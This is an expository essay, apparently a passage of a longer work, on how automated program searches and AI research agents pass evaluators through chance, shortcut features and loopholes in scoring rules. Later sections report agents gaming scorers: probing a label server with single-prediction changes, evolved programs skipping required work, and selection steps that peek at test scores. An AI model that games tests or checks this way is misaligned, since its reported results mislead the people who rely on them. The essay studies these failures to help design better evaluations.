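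This procedure satisfies *differential privacy*, which means that replacing any one example in the holdout would barely change the probabilities of the possible answers. The answers therefore carry little information about particular examples, and further processing cannot extract more. If the holdout is large enough, the answers stay close to the true averages with high probability, whatever questions the analyst asks, even if each depends on earlier answers. The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions, because the budget limits only how many times the training figure turns out to be wrong.

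In the coin-toss case, a random classifier is right about half the time on both sets. The attacker would get back accuracies from the training set and learn almost nothing about the held-out labels.

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, the published score can improve only about 100 times between 0 and 100 per cent. Everything a participant has learned from the leaderboard therefore fits in a short message listing the rounds on which the score improved and the new values. Because few such messages are possible, there are few candidates that the participant could have been led to submit, and the bound for candidates chosen in advance covers all of them together.

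The Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), so it hardly grows with the number of submissions. But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimated that guaranteeing an error of 0.01 requires about a million examples, which few competitions have. It also objected that a participant can escape the rule by opening a new account for every submission. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) attacked the Ladder over repeated rounds and found considerably less overfitting when the Ladder required stronger evidence of improvement. It also proposed publishing an average over random resamplings of the test data, which hides more of the detail that an attacker needs.

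Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman proved in 2014 that preventing false discovery is computationally hard when an analyst can adapt freely. Blum and Hardt summarise this result and a later one by Thomas Steinke and Ullman as showing that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about *n*² adaptively chosen questions from *n* examples. For 10,000 examples, that is about a hundred million questions. The Ladder avoids this limit by doing an easier task, accurately estimating only the best score so far.

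That is fine for a leaderboard but awkward for a search. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve learn from several good candidates at once, including some that are not the best so far. The Ladder would return the same score for every candidate that failed to set a record.

### Kaggle and ImageNet

People who compete on benchmarks have mostly done much less damage than a determined attacker could in theory. Blum and Hardt give an early example, using the submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, in which 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 examples and the private one 8,400. With 1,785 submissions and 3,600 yes-or-no labels, the voting attack would score about 71 per cent on the public leaderboard by pure guesswork. In the actual contest, the leading 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones,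 and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Larger studies followed in 2019. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections long used to compare models, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10, more likely because the new images were slightly harder than because the old ones had been reused for years. The models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images came with even larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, later models should have gained less on the new ones.

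Roelofs and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the public and private leaderboards of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Mania and colleagues offered part of the reason in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. Good models tend to share more mistakes than their accuracy alone would predict, so when a hundred of them are tested, one is much less likely to score well by luck than if the hundred were unrelated. Blum and Hardt had noticed the same similarity among the best entries in the photograph contest, whereas the random lists in their attack have nothing in common.

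Blum and Hardt suggest another reason. A researcher who uses the held-out score only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last is unknowingly following the Ladder's rule.

These findings may not carry over to automated search. A loop that keeps any improvement, however small, does not follow the Ladder's rule. It can also make far more attempts than the photograph contest received. FunSearch drew around a million samples in its cap set work. The argument from similarity could go either way. Proposals from one language model probably resemble one another, which makes passing by chance less likely, but people who run these searches often push for variety. In one AlphaEvolve search, described below, a prompt asked the model for a "crazy idea" that nobody else would think of.

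Another reason for optimism, largely independent of who is searching, is that in many searches each candidate is a program that trains on separate data and then makes predictions. Unlike the random lists, such a program can't easily set each held-out answer independently. It can still benefit from a lucky starting point or data split, and the evidence from research agents so far mostly concerns that kind of luck.

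### Research agents on MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions and awards simulated medals based on where they would have placed among the human entrants. An agent typically writes many programs, scores them on validation data and submits the one with the best score. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of attempts winning a medal would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if the agents had instead submitted whichever of their programs did best on the hidden test. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a warning that progress on a proxy may not carry over to a protected test.

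The figure does not measure overfitting, though the warning is fair. No agent could honestly choose a program by its test score, and doing so would beat choosing by validation score even if nobody had ever reused the validation data. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs that all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and make independent errors. On a test with 2,500 examples, the standard deviation of a score is 0.8 points, so the highest test score will be about 82 per cent. The program with the best validation score will get about 80 per cent on the test. The two-point gap comes entirely from noise in the test scores. When the programs differ in quality, noise in the validation scores widens the gap because it sometimes puts a worse program first.

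Separating overfitting from noise requires changing how the evaluation works. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) did this in *AIRA2*, using an evolutionary search on 30 of the competitions. In the standard setup, each program splits the data in its own way and reports its own validation score. They instead fixed the split, setting aside 10 per cent of the labelled data for scoring candidates during the search and another 10 per cent for choosing the final one. The agents saw neither set of labels, and a separate process computed the scores.

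The measure was percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entrants that the agent would have beaten. With self-reported scores, the average was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so two more days of searching did not raise the average. With the hidden fixed split, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period.

The more telling comparison is between two ways of choosing the final program. If the search had overfitted the set it used for scoring, then choosing by that set should have given worse and worse test results as the search went on, while the untouched set should have done better. In fact, test results kept improving under both methods, and the difference between them was marginal. The gap to the best possible choice was about 4 percentile points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72. (This can't be compared directly with the 9 to 13 points that Toledo and colleagues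 found, because medal rates and percentile ranks are different scales.)

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the decline in earlier systems came from noisy evaluation rather than memorising the validation data. Some programs happened to be scored on an easy split, and others had bugs that inflated their scores. One kind of bug gave a perfect validation score on any split and prevented any further progress. The new arrangement removed these problems all at once, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. But the comparison between the two final choices is good evidence that overfitting to a fixed set was small in these runs.

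This result is evidence against a general rule that frozen evaluators are bad. The frozen evaluator did better here because the alternative tested each candidate on its own split of the data. A program that wins because its split was easy has passed by chance, even though it has memorised nothing.

The result may not hold for much longer searches. On the competitions that need the most computing, an agent with one processor can evaluate only about 1 to 20 candidates a day. Eight such agents working for three days would evaluate a few hundred at most, whereas AlphaEvolve can evaluate thousands. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

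### AlphaEvolve and the misuse probes

A search with more candidates gave a more mixed result. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted a low-compute way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used *probes*, small classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini model as it processes a request. AlphaEvolve started from an existing probe design and tried about 2,500 alternatives, scoring each by its weighted error on validation data.

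The search reduced test error from 3.53 per cent to 2.53 per cent, about as good as the best probes that Kramár and colleagues designed by hand. Yet the gain on the test data was smaller than they expected from the validation scores. They think the search was partly "climbing randomness". A probe's performance depends on its *seed*, which determines the random numbers that set its initial state, and some seeds happened to suit the error measure. A mediocre design with a lucky seed could therefore displace a better one. They responded by training each design with several seeds before scoring it.

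Chance probably doesn't explain all of the shrinkage. The test data were deliberately drawn from different sources than the validation data. For example, the harmless requests in the validation set were unrelated to programming, while the ordinary harmless requests in the test set were all about programming. Some of the shrinkage may therefore come from features that worked on the validation sources but not on the test sources. Testing on fresh data from the validation sources would have separated the two explanations, but the paper does not report such a test.

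The same paper also reports how much a lucky seed helps. The researchers trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Its test error was 0.8 percentage points lower on average than that of the seed in the middle of the validation ranking, and 0.3 points lower for the median design. Choosing a better design helped far more than selecting seeds by this noisy score, with a gap of 3.9 points between the simplest probe and the best one.

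### When the selection step sees the test

All these safeguards depend on keeping the final test out of the search. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) checked whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, do this. Both systems carry out a research project from first idea to finished paper, and both have an internal step that compares experiments and picks the most promising one to develop or report.

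The researchers invented a task in which a program has to work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so that no model could have seen it in training. They took five experiments from each project, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test scores alike. Then they reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score now had the worst test score. A selection step that ignored the test would have made the same choices as before. Each system made 200 choices under each condition:

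| | Picked the best on validation | Picked the worst on validation |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |

In both systems the test scores influenced the choice, and in The AI Scientist v2 they dominated it. Once test scores have helped to choose the winner, they are validation scores, and the figure in the finished paper is too high on average. A careful person might make the same mistake, by hesitating over an experiment that did well on validation and badly on the test. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data, but the selection step alone was enough to bias the reported scores.

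A reader would have trouble noticing this selection problem from the finished paper alone. Luo and colleagues asked another language model to judge which projects had it, in a set where half did. The model was right 53.5 per cent of the time when it saw only the paper, barely better than chance, and 70 per cent of the time when it also saw the logs and code. The logs record the experiments that the system tried and dropped, and without them a reader can't tell whether the reported score came from the only attempt or the best of many.

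## Passing by a regularity that the test shares with the training data

Testing a candidate on fresh data from the same source shows whether it passed by chance, but not whether it relies on a pattern found throughout the source, because every new sample also contains that pattern.

Suppose someone wants a program that tells cows from camels in photographs. Their collection of photographs has equal numbers of each animal, with 95 per cent of the cows standing on grass and 95 per cent of the camels on sand. A search has found two candidate programs. One uses only the ground, and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. The other uses only the animal's shape. It is wrong 10 per cent of the time because some animals are distant or half hidden, and this error rate is the same wherever the photographs come from.

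| Source of the photographs | Ground detector | Shape detector |
|---|---|---|
| The original collection, or new photographs like it | 95% | 90% |
| A place where both animals stand on either ground equally often | 50% | 90% |
| A place where the pairing is reversed | 5% | 90% |

An evaluator that uses the original collection will prefer the ground detector, and more photographs make that result more certain. If the two detectors make independent errors, the shape detector will score higher about one time in ten on 100 photographs, and almost never on 10,000. Combining their answers doesn't help. When they disagree, the ground detector is right about two times in three, so the highest-scoring rule always follows the ground detector. A stronger search is therefore more likely to end up with the wrong mechanism here.

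The shapes-and-backgrounds experiment by Li and colleagues has the same structure. The problem also limits the new ImageNet test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues copied the original collection procedure, which was the right way to look for models fitted to accidental features of the old images. But if objects tend to appear against the same backgrounds in both sets, a model that relies on backgrounds will do well on both. Similarly, the orbit network's success on new solar systems from the same simulator could not show that it had learned gravity.

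### Shortcuts and underspecification

Geirhos and colleagues use the term *shortcut learning* for learning a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. The network would have kept passing tests that used more scans from the same hospitals.

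A test under changed conditions exposes only the shortcuts that depend on what the designers changed. In the pictures of stars and moons, the two shapes differed in position, and the moons were also smaller, so a program could have told them apart by counting white pixels. Testing with shapes of random sizes would rule out pixel counting, but it would not catch a network that uses position.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a related problem. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently on data from other sources. Suppose the photographs of cows and camels were clearer, so that the shape detector also scored 95 per cent. The two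 candidates would then tie, and the search might return whichever it happened to try first.

A shortcut is a feature that a candidate uses, whereas underspecification is a property of the procedure that produces candidates. In the original example, the best score requires the shortcut, so every successful search ends up with the same flaw. With the clearer photographs, a candidate with the intended mechanism is among the top scorers, but the evaluator doesn't favor it over the others. Repeating the training with different random seeds and testing the results under changed conditions can help tell these situations apart. If all the copies fail in the same way, the evaluator is probably rewarding a spurious feature, but if only some fail, the procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found that different seeds can lead to different shortcuts, so the two problems can also occur together.

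They ran this check on ResNet-50, a standard image network, by training 50 copies on ImageNet with different seeds. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. The problem remained with much more training data. Copies of a bigger network, first trained on about 300 million images, differed by 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

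### Epidemics and genetic risk scores

Underspecification can occur even when the form of the model is exactly right. D'Amour and colleagues show this with the SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Its two parameters are the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β or D separately.

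Suppose infections are growing at a rate of 0.1 per day. An infectious period D of 20 days with β = 0.15 fits this, and so does a period of one day with β = 1.1. In a city of a million people, the model predicts a peak of about 300,000 people infected at once with the first pair and about 4,000 with the second. Both pairs would fit more counts from the same early weeks about equally well. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated data, the forecast depended on the initial value of D. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

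One example from genetics uses real data. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Some variants affect the trait, and others are merely correlated with those that do, often so closely that they predict it almost equally well. Researchers therefore group correlated variants into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues used data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank to build 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants from the clusters.

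All 1,000 scores did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. A search that kept the score with the best results on British test data would have chosen little better than at random for non-British participants.

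### The search for activation functions

In these examples, nobody had scored the candidates outside the training source before choosing one. Vitvitskyi and colleagues did score candidates that way in their search for activation functions at Google DeepMind, published in February 2026, but the search still produced functions that worked only in its own test environment.

ReLU, the standard activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GELU is a smoother version of it. In an earlier search, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (*Searching for Activation Functions*, 2017) built candidate functions from a fixed list of simple operations and tested them in small networks. They worried that the winners might work only in small networks, so they tried eight of them in three larger ones. Six still worked well, and two of those matched or beat ReLU in all three.

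The DeepMind search could propose far more kinds of function, because AlphaEvolve's language models could write any activation function as a Python program, within a limit on computation. To score each one, the evaluator built a network with three internal layers of 64 units, trained it for 50 steps on artificial curves, and measured its error. The curves included random polynomials, waves on a sphere and 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Vitvitskyi and colleagues call this their "small-scale lab".

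The networks were trained on one range of inputs and tested on another. For example, a network might be trained on inputs between 0 and 0.5 and tested on inputs between 0.5 and 1, or trained on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested on inputs between −1 and 0.

The search rediscovered known functions, including GELU and Swish, which was also one of the two best functions from the 2017 search. It also found new combinations, such as GELU-Sinc, which multiplies GELU(*x*) by 1 + sin(π*x*)/(2π*x*). This adds a ripple to GELU. For large positive inputs, the ripple's amplitude stays at about 0.16 while GELU keeps growing, so the ripple becomes a smaller fraction of the output.

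Later functions used the *batch*, the group of examples that a network processes together. Turbulent computes the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of all the numbers reaching a layer from the batch, and returns

sign(*x*) × ln(1 + |*x*|/2) + 0.2 × exp(−*z*²/2) × sin(2*x*), where *z* = (*x* − *m*)/*s*.

The first term grows slowly with the size of the input. The second adds ripples that are strongest near the batch mean, so the result for one example depends on the other examples in the batch.

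Vitvitskyi and colleagues then put the functions into established networks and trained them from scratch on standard data sets, including the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. GMTU and GELUSine in the table are two more of the search's discoveries:

| Activation function | Error in the lab | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent | 0.030 | 88.6% | 61.0% |
| GMTU | 0.052 | 91.5% | 67.6% |
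| GELUSine | 0.055 | 94.6% | 74.5% |
| GELU-Sinc | 0.069 | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| GELU | 0.079 | 94.8% | 74.5% |
| ReLU | 0.093 | 94.7% | 73.5% |

Turbulent had about a third of ReLU's error in the lab, but its accuracy on ImageNet was 12.5 points lower. The two had identical errors on the lab's training range, so Turbulent's lab advantage came entirely from the out-of-range test, the part of the evaluator meant to guard against this kind of failure.

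The safeguard failed because the outer range never changed. No network trained on it, but the search received every candidate's score on it. The lab also kept the networks small, the training short and the way it built batches the same. A function could exploit any of these conditions and still do well on the outer range.

Turbulent's success in the lab was probably not due to chance. Each run of the search used only one family of curves, and Turbulent came from a run on Feynman's equations. Yet it also had a lower error than GELU on two families of polynomials and on the waves on a sphere. The researchers had picked their finalists by performance across the whole collection, so those other families had already influenced the selection. Still, an advantage on several kinds of curve suggests that the function benefits from something common to the whole lab.

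It is less clear what that something is. Vitvitskyi and colleagues point to statistics of the artificial data. Every test batch came from a range the network had not seen. One possibility is that the batch's mean therefore indicated that the inputs had shifted, and Turbulent's ripples moved with that mean. Batches of ordinary photographs would give no comparable signal.

But the results for GMTU suggest that batch statistics are not the whole explanation. GMTU doesn't use them, yet it also beat GELU in the lab and did worse than ReLU on both image collections. GMTU and Turbulent both compress large inputs. They turn an input of 2 into roughly 0.6, while GELU returns about 1.95. Compression may do little harm in a network with three internal layers and much more in the 50-layer network used for ImageNet. Testing a version of Turbulent without the batch statistics would help separate the two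 explanations.

Other functions from the same lab, found in runs on other curves, did transfer. GELU-Sinc scored 88.7 per cent on CLRS-30, compared with 86.2 for ReLU. That benchmark trains networks to carry out textbook algorithms on inputs of up to 16 items, then tests them on inputs of 64. GELU-Sinc also did better than ReLU at predicting which molecules with unfamiliar structures inhibit HIV. On the photographs, however, plain GELU did at least as well as GELU-Sinc, so the added ripple did not help there.

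A search guided by a frozen evaluator can therefore find useful results and then move on to ones that transfer less well. Vitvitskyi and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" between lab score and transfer, but they needed other data sets to find it, because the function with the lowest lab error had the lowest accuracy on both image collections. Using those data sets to call GELU-Sinc the best overall turned them into validation data, so confirming its lead would require new ones.

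Instructing the language models to propose functions that would generalise beyond the training data, and to justify each one mathematically, did not prevent the failure either. The models supplied justifications, such as the claim in the comments of Turbulent's code that its ripples keep the flow of information from becoming too "laminar". Restricting the candidates would have been more effective against the use of batch statistics. The 2017 search could not have found functions that use them, because its building blocks had no access to the other examples in a batch. But such a restriction may also rule out good functions that nobody has thought of.

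### Thompson's circuit

A shared regularity can also come from the equipment. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. The copies differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test images, and the smaller number of photographs from the new camera did not easily explain the extra variation.

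The best-known case of a search exploiting its equipment is from the 1990s, when Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used evolutionary search to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He used a reconfigurable chip, on which software sets what each cell does and how the cells connect. His evaluator loaded each candidate onto the same small area of the same chip, played the tones and measured the output. The candidates had no clock signal, which digital designers normally use to synchronize a circuit's parts.

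The search found a circuit that distinguished the tones almost perfectly with very few cells. Some of those cells had no connection through which they could normally affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. The circuit was using physical properties of the silicon that chip designers ordinarily try to keep from affecting a circuit's behaviour. The same design performed worse when he moved it to another part of the chip, and it was also sensitive to temperature.

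Playing more tones to the original circuit would not have revealed this dependence, because every test would have used the same silicon under similar conditions. Thompson found it by moving the circuit and changing the temperature. He published his measurements, which is unusual. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers mostly share such surprises as informal anecdotes. It collects 26 from machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved.

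### When the shortcut is a real cause

Thompson's circuit was arguably a legitimate solution. The silicon's physical properties really did cause the correct output, and someone who needed only one device, on that chip and at that temperature, would have had no reason to complain. Geirhos and colleagues point out that many shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the ground under it, reflect natural relationships, since cows do graze on grass. They also accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Batch statistics have an accepted use too. Batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's inputs by the mean and spread of the batch, is standard in image networks, including the ones in which Turbulent did badly.

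The objection is right that no feature is a shortcut in itself. A feature can be a real cause and still be a shortcut if the cause operates in the test but not where people will use the result. A feature that causes nothing can also be a good predictor if its relationship to the answer is stable. In the cows and camels example, the ground detector is the better choice wherever the pairing of animal and ground holds in more than 90 per cent of photographs. A survey that will only cover the original region should use it. But the evaluator measures the pairing only in its own collection, so anyone who wants to use the program elsewhere has to find out how often the pairing holds there.

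This defence fails for Turbulent, because Vitvitskyi and colleagues were looking for functions that people could reuse in other networks. It helps only a little with the pneumonia network. A hospital's pneumonia rate is real evidence about a patient, and a doctor would reasonably take it into account. But the rate is the same for every patient there, so it cannot help to decide which of them has the disease.

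A relationship can also hold in the domain of use until people start using the candidate. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was an excellent predictor of cancer, and it may even have added information missing from the rest of the photograph, since the doctors had examined the patients. But if doctors use the network to help them decide which lesions are cancerous, they will give it photographs taken before anyone has marked the lesions.

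## Passing by a gap in the scoring rule

When a candidate exploits a gap in the scoring rule, its score is wrong even for the output being scored, whereas the skin-lesion network's score was accurate for the photographs it was tested on.

A scoring gap exists if the scorer accepts at least one output that the task doesn't allow. In the toy divisibility exam, the scorer accepts the answer "yes no", although the task asks for one answer. (A scorer can also reject outputs that the task allows. That may hide a discovery, but it can't produce an empty pass.) A gap distorts a search only if the search reaches one of the disallowed outputs and that output scores higher than the outputs that the task allows. Exploiting a gap leaves the scorer unchanged, whereas tampering changes the scorer, its data or its records. The defence against tampering is to keep all three out of the program's reach.

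### A cache, a load balancer and a network planner

As a language model reads a text, it stores intermediate results for each token, or piece of a word, in a "KV cache". For long texts, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, to search for programs that decide which tokens to drop. Each candidate ranked the tokens and listed those to keep, and the evaluator measured how well the model answered questions with the remaining cache. One edit removed the step that cut the list to the permitted length. The new program kept the entire cache, so the model lost no information and the program got a very high score. The evaluator did not check whether the program had stayed within its memory budget.

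*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied three search systems of this kind to ten problems in computer systems. One problem concerned language models that divide their work among many sub-networks called experts. A load balancer copies the busy experts and spreads them over the processors. Half of its score was for speed and half for evenness, which is the average load on a processor divided by the heaviest load. One candidate achieved high evenness by giving 97 per cent of the experts zero weight, which left very little to balance but ignored experts that the model needs.

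The network planner is harder to catch. Its task, Cloudcast, is to send data to several cloud regions as cheaply as possible. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) discovered in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that the simulator calculated the bill from link data the program itself had submitted, instead of from the network it had been given. Some programs delivered all the data and were charged a fraction of the true cost. The output consists of a route and the link data, and the task allows only link data that match the real network.

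Counting the cached tokens or the experts in use would expose the first two programs. The planner passes such a check because all the data arrive, and rerunning it only reproduces the false price. To expose it, Oved and colleagues had to compare the submitted network with the real one.

### An audit of five scorers

The planner turned up in an audit that Oved and colleagues carried out for another purpose. They wanted to know whether evolutionary search does better than asking a language model for many independent programs, once both have the same computing budget. They had logs of 600 runs, covering five tasks and three search methods, with 40 runs for each combination and 200 proposals in each run. Before comparing the scores, they checked whether the best programs had done the task:

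| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Language-model serving | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Network planning | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Network planning | False price | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | No invalid output | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | No invalid output | 0 of 120 |

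Three of the five scorers therefore accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The other two, which have no known gap, score geometry problems by checking the finished arrangement of circles or points.

On the transaction task, a rare exploit accounted for all of one search method's apparent fivefold advantage. The task is to order 300 database transactions so that they interfere with each other as little as possible. The best program from that method, AdaEvolve, scored 5.06 times as high as the best independently written one, but it had scheduled only three transactions. Once Oved and colleagues required all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02. The ratio for a second method, OpenEvolve, fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and the ratio for the third, EvoX, stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs had scheduled every transaction.

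This gap may come from an easily overlooked assumption. Cheng and colleagues, whose group assembled the transaction task, explain that maximising throughput here is equivalent to finishing in the least time. That is true if every schedule contains the same transactions, but a program that can leave some out can finish early by doing less work.

Only 2.5 per cent of the transaction runs ended with the exploit, but people usually keep the best result from many runs. If each run has a 2.5 per cent chance of finding an exploit that outscores every honest program, the best of 40 runs will be an exploit about 64 per cent of the time.

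A gap can also exist without affecting the final result. The two planners that sent no data were the best programs in their own runs, but programs from other runs that did send the data scored higher. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three computer-systems tasks with a different language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 winning transaction schedules they checked left anything out. Three cases with one model and none with the other are too few to conclude that the models differ in this respect.

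### How selection spreads an exploit

In the worst transaction run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. More than a third of the run's candidates got the same score as these programs. The search builds new programs from old ones that scored well, so it did not have to rediscover the exploit each time.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) takes its search settings from OpenEvolve's official configuration for a circle-packing task. The search keeps five separate populations, called islands, with at most five programs on each.

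1. An edit happens to produce an exploit, which gets the highest score on its island.
2. For 70 per cent of new programs, the search picks a parent from the top fifth of the island. With five programs, the top fifth is a single program, the exploit.
3. Its descendants start from its code, so most of them inherit the exploit. They score about as well and take places that honest programs would have had.
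4. The other 30 per cent of parents come from the remaining four places, which increasingly hold copies of the exploit as well.
5. After every 50 programs, the search copies the best ones to neighbouring islands, where the same thing happens.

The search keeps several islands to avoid settling too early on one idea, but copying between them also spreads exploits.

An honest program can't easily outrank an exploit once the search has found one. In the transaction task, the exploit scored 21,277, while the best honest programs reached about 4,400. Even with double the performance, the best honest schedule would still rank below the exploit. A search that finds an exploit early may waste most of its remaining budget on variations of it.

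Independent sampling can also produce an exploit, but it doesn't use the exploit to generate other programs, so removing it leaves the rest unchanged. An evolutionary search can build new programs from the exploit, and removing it after the run does not recover the legitimate programs that the search would otherwise have tried.

### What AlphaEvolve's users found

Scoring gaps are also common in mathematics, despite its exact problem statements. For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 11 mathematicians set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months on problems they chose. One found that a program had returned a new kind of list with its own definition of length. Another said it "takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". A third had repeatedly thought a search was doing well when "it was cheating".

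The mathematicians learned not to rely on the score. They looked at pictures of the objects the programs had constructed, which was quicker than reading a thousand lines of code and often showed whether the progress was real. They also ran short trial searches, corrected the scoring rule and started again before committing to a run of several days. Some added a second measure that counted violations, so they could search for the best score among candidates with none.

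### Anthropic's automated researchers

In the cases so far, the search was for a program. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic search for a method of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on the true labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days.

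The agents never had direct access to the true labels. They submitted predictions to a separate server, as often as they liked, and received a score. They still found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On coding questions, they wrote and ran tests to find out which solutions worked. This gave correct labels without using the weak teacher or the strong model, and the scorer checked only the labels.
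- On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. On coding questions, they also worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those groups were more often correct.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one.
- They changed single predictions to see whether the score rose, and so recovered the true labels of the examples they were least sure of.

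The first of these is a pure scoring gap. The patterns in the answers are shared regularities, and the lucky seeds are chance. The last is the loop from the toy divisibility exam. One metric was vulnerable to all three routes. Wen and colleagues had included test data from a different distribution, the usual protection against shared regularities, but methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data did well on that test data too.

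None of the researchers had predicted these exploits. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same exploits came back.

The 0.97 still has some value. Wen and colleagues ran the main search on the chat data because it had proved the hardest to exploit. But that data also guided the search, so their test set was in effect a validation set, as they acknowledge. Results on other data are better evidence. The best method also worked on the mathematics and coding sets, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. A trial of one leading method in Anthropic's production system gained half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they hadn't drawn out the larger model's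 knowledge well enough, so the trial is inconclusive.

### When the scorer leaves out a requirement

A gap can be as simple as a missing objective. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved agent harnesses, which are the prompts, tools, checks and control code around a language model. The harnesses were for writing software that should both work and resist attack. A search that scores only whether the software works can raise its score by loosening a security check.

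One study evolved harnesses on 30 tasks from a single benchmark, SecRepoBench, and tested them on 30 others with unfamiliar types of crash. When the search scored solutions only on whether they worked, the share of secure solutions rose by 3.3 percentage points on the search tasks and fell by 3.4 on the new ones. Each change amounts to a single task, so the safest reading is that security hardly changed.

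Adding security to the score closed this gap, but a search could still fit its 30 search tasks too closely for its gains to carry over fully to new ones. One earlier method, which combined function and security in a single number, raised security by 20 points on the search tasks but did not raise it on the new ones. Yu and colleagues' method keeps the two objectives apart and separates general parts of the harness from parts specific to the benchmark. It gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20.0 on the new ones.

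### Stricter checks

The obvious fix for a scoring gap is to add the missing check. Poudel and colleagues now require a program that selects individual tokens to return exactly the permitted number, with no repeats. For programs that keep whole chunks of text, the number depends on the code that selects the chunks, so the rule is only as strong as the limits on changing that code. Cheng and colleagues required the load balancer to keep at least one copy of every expert.

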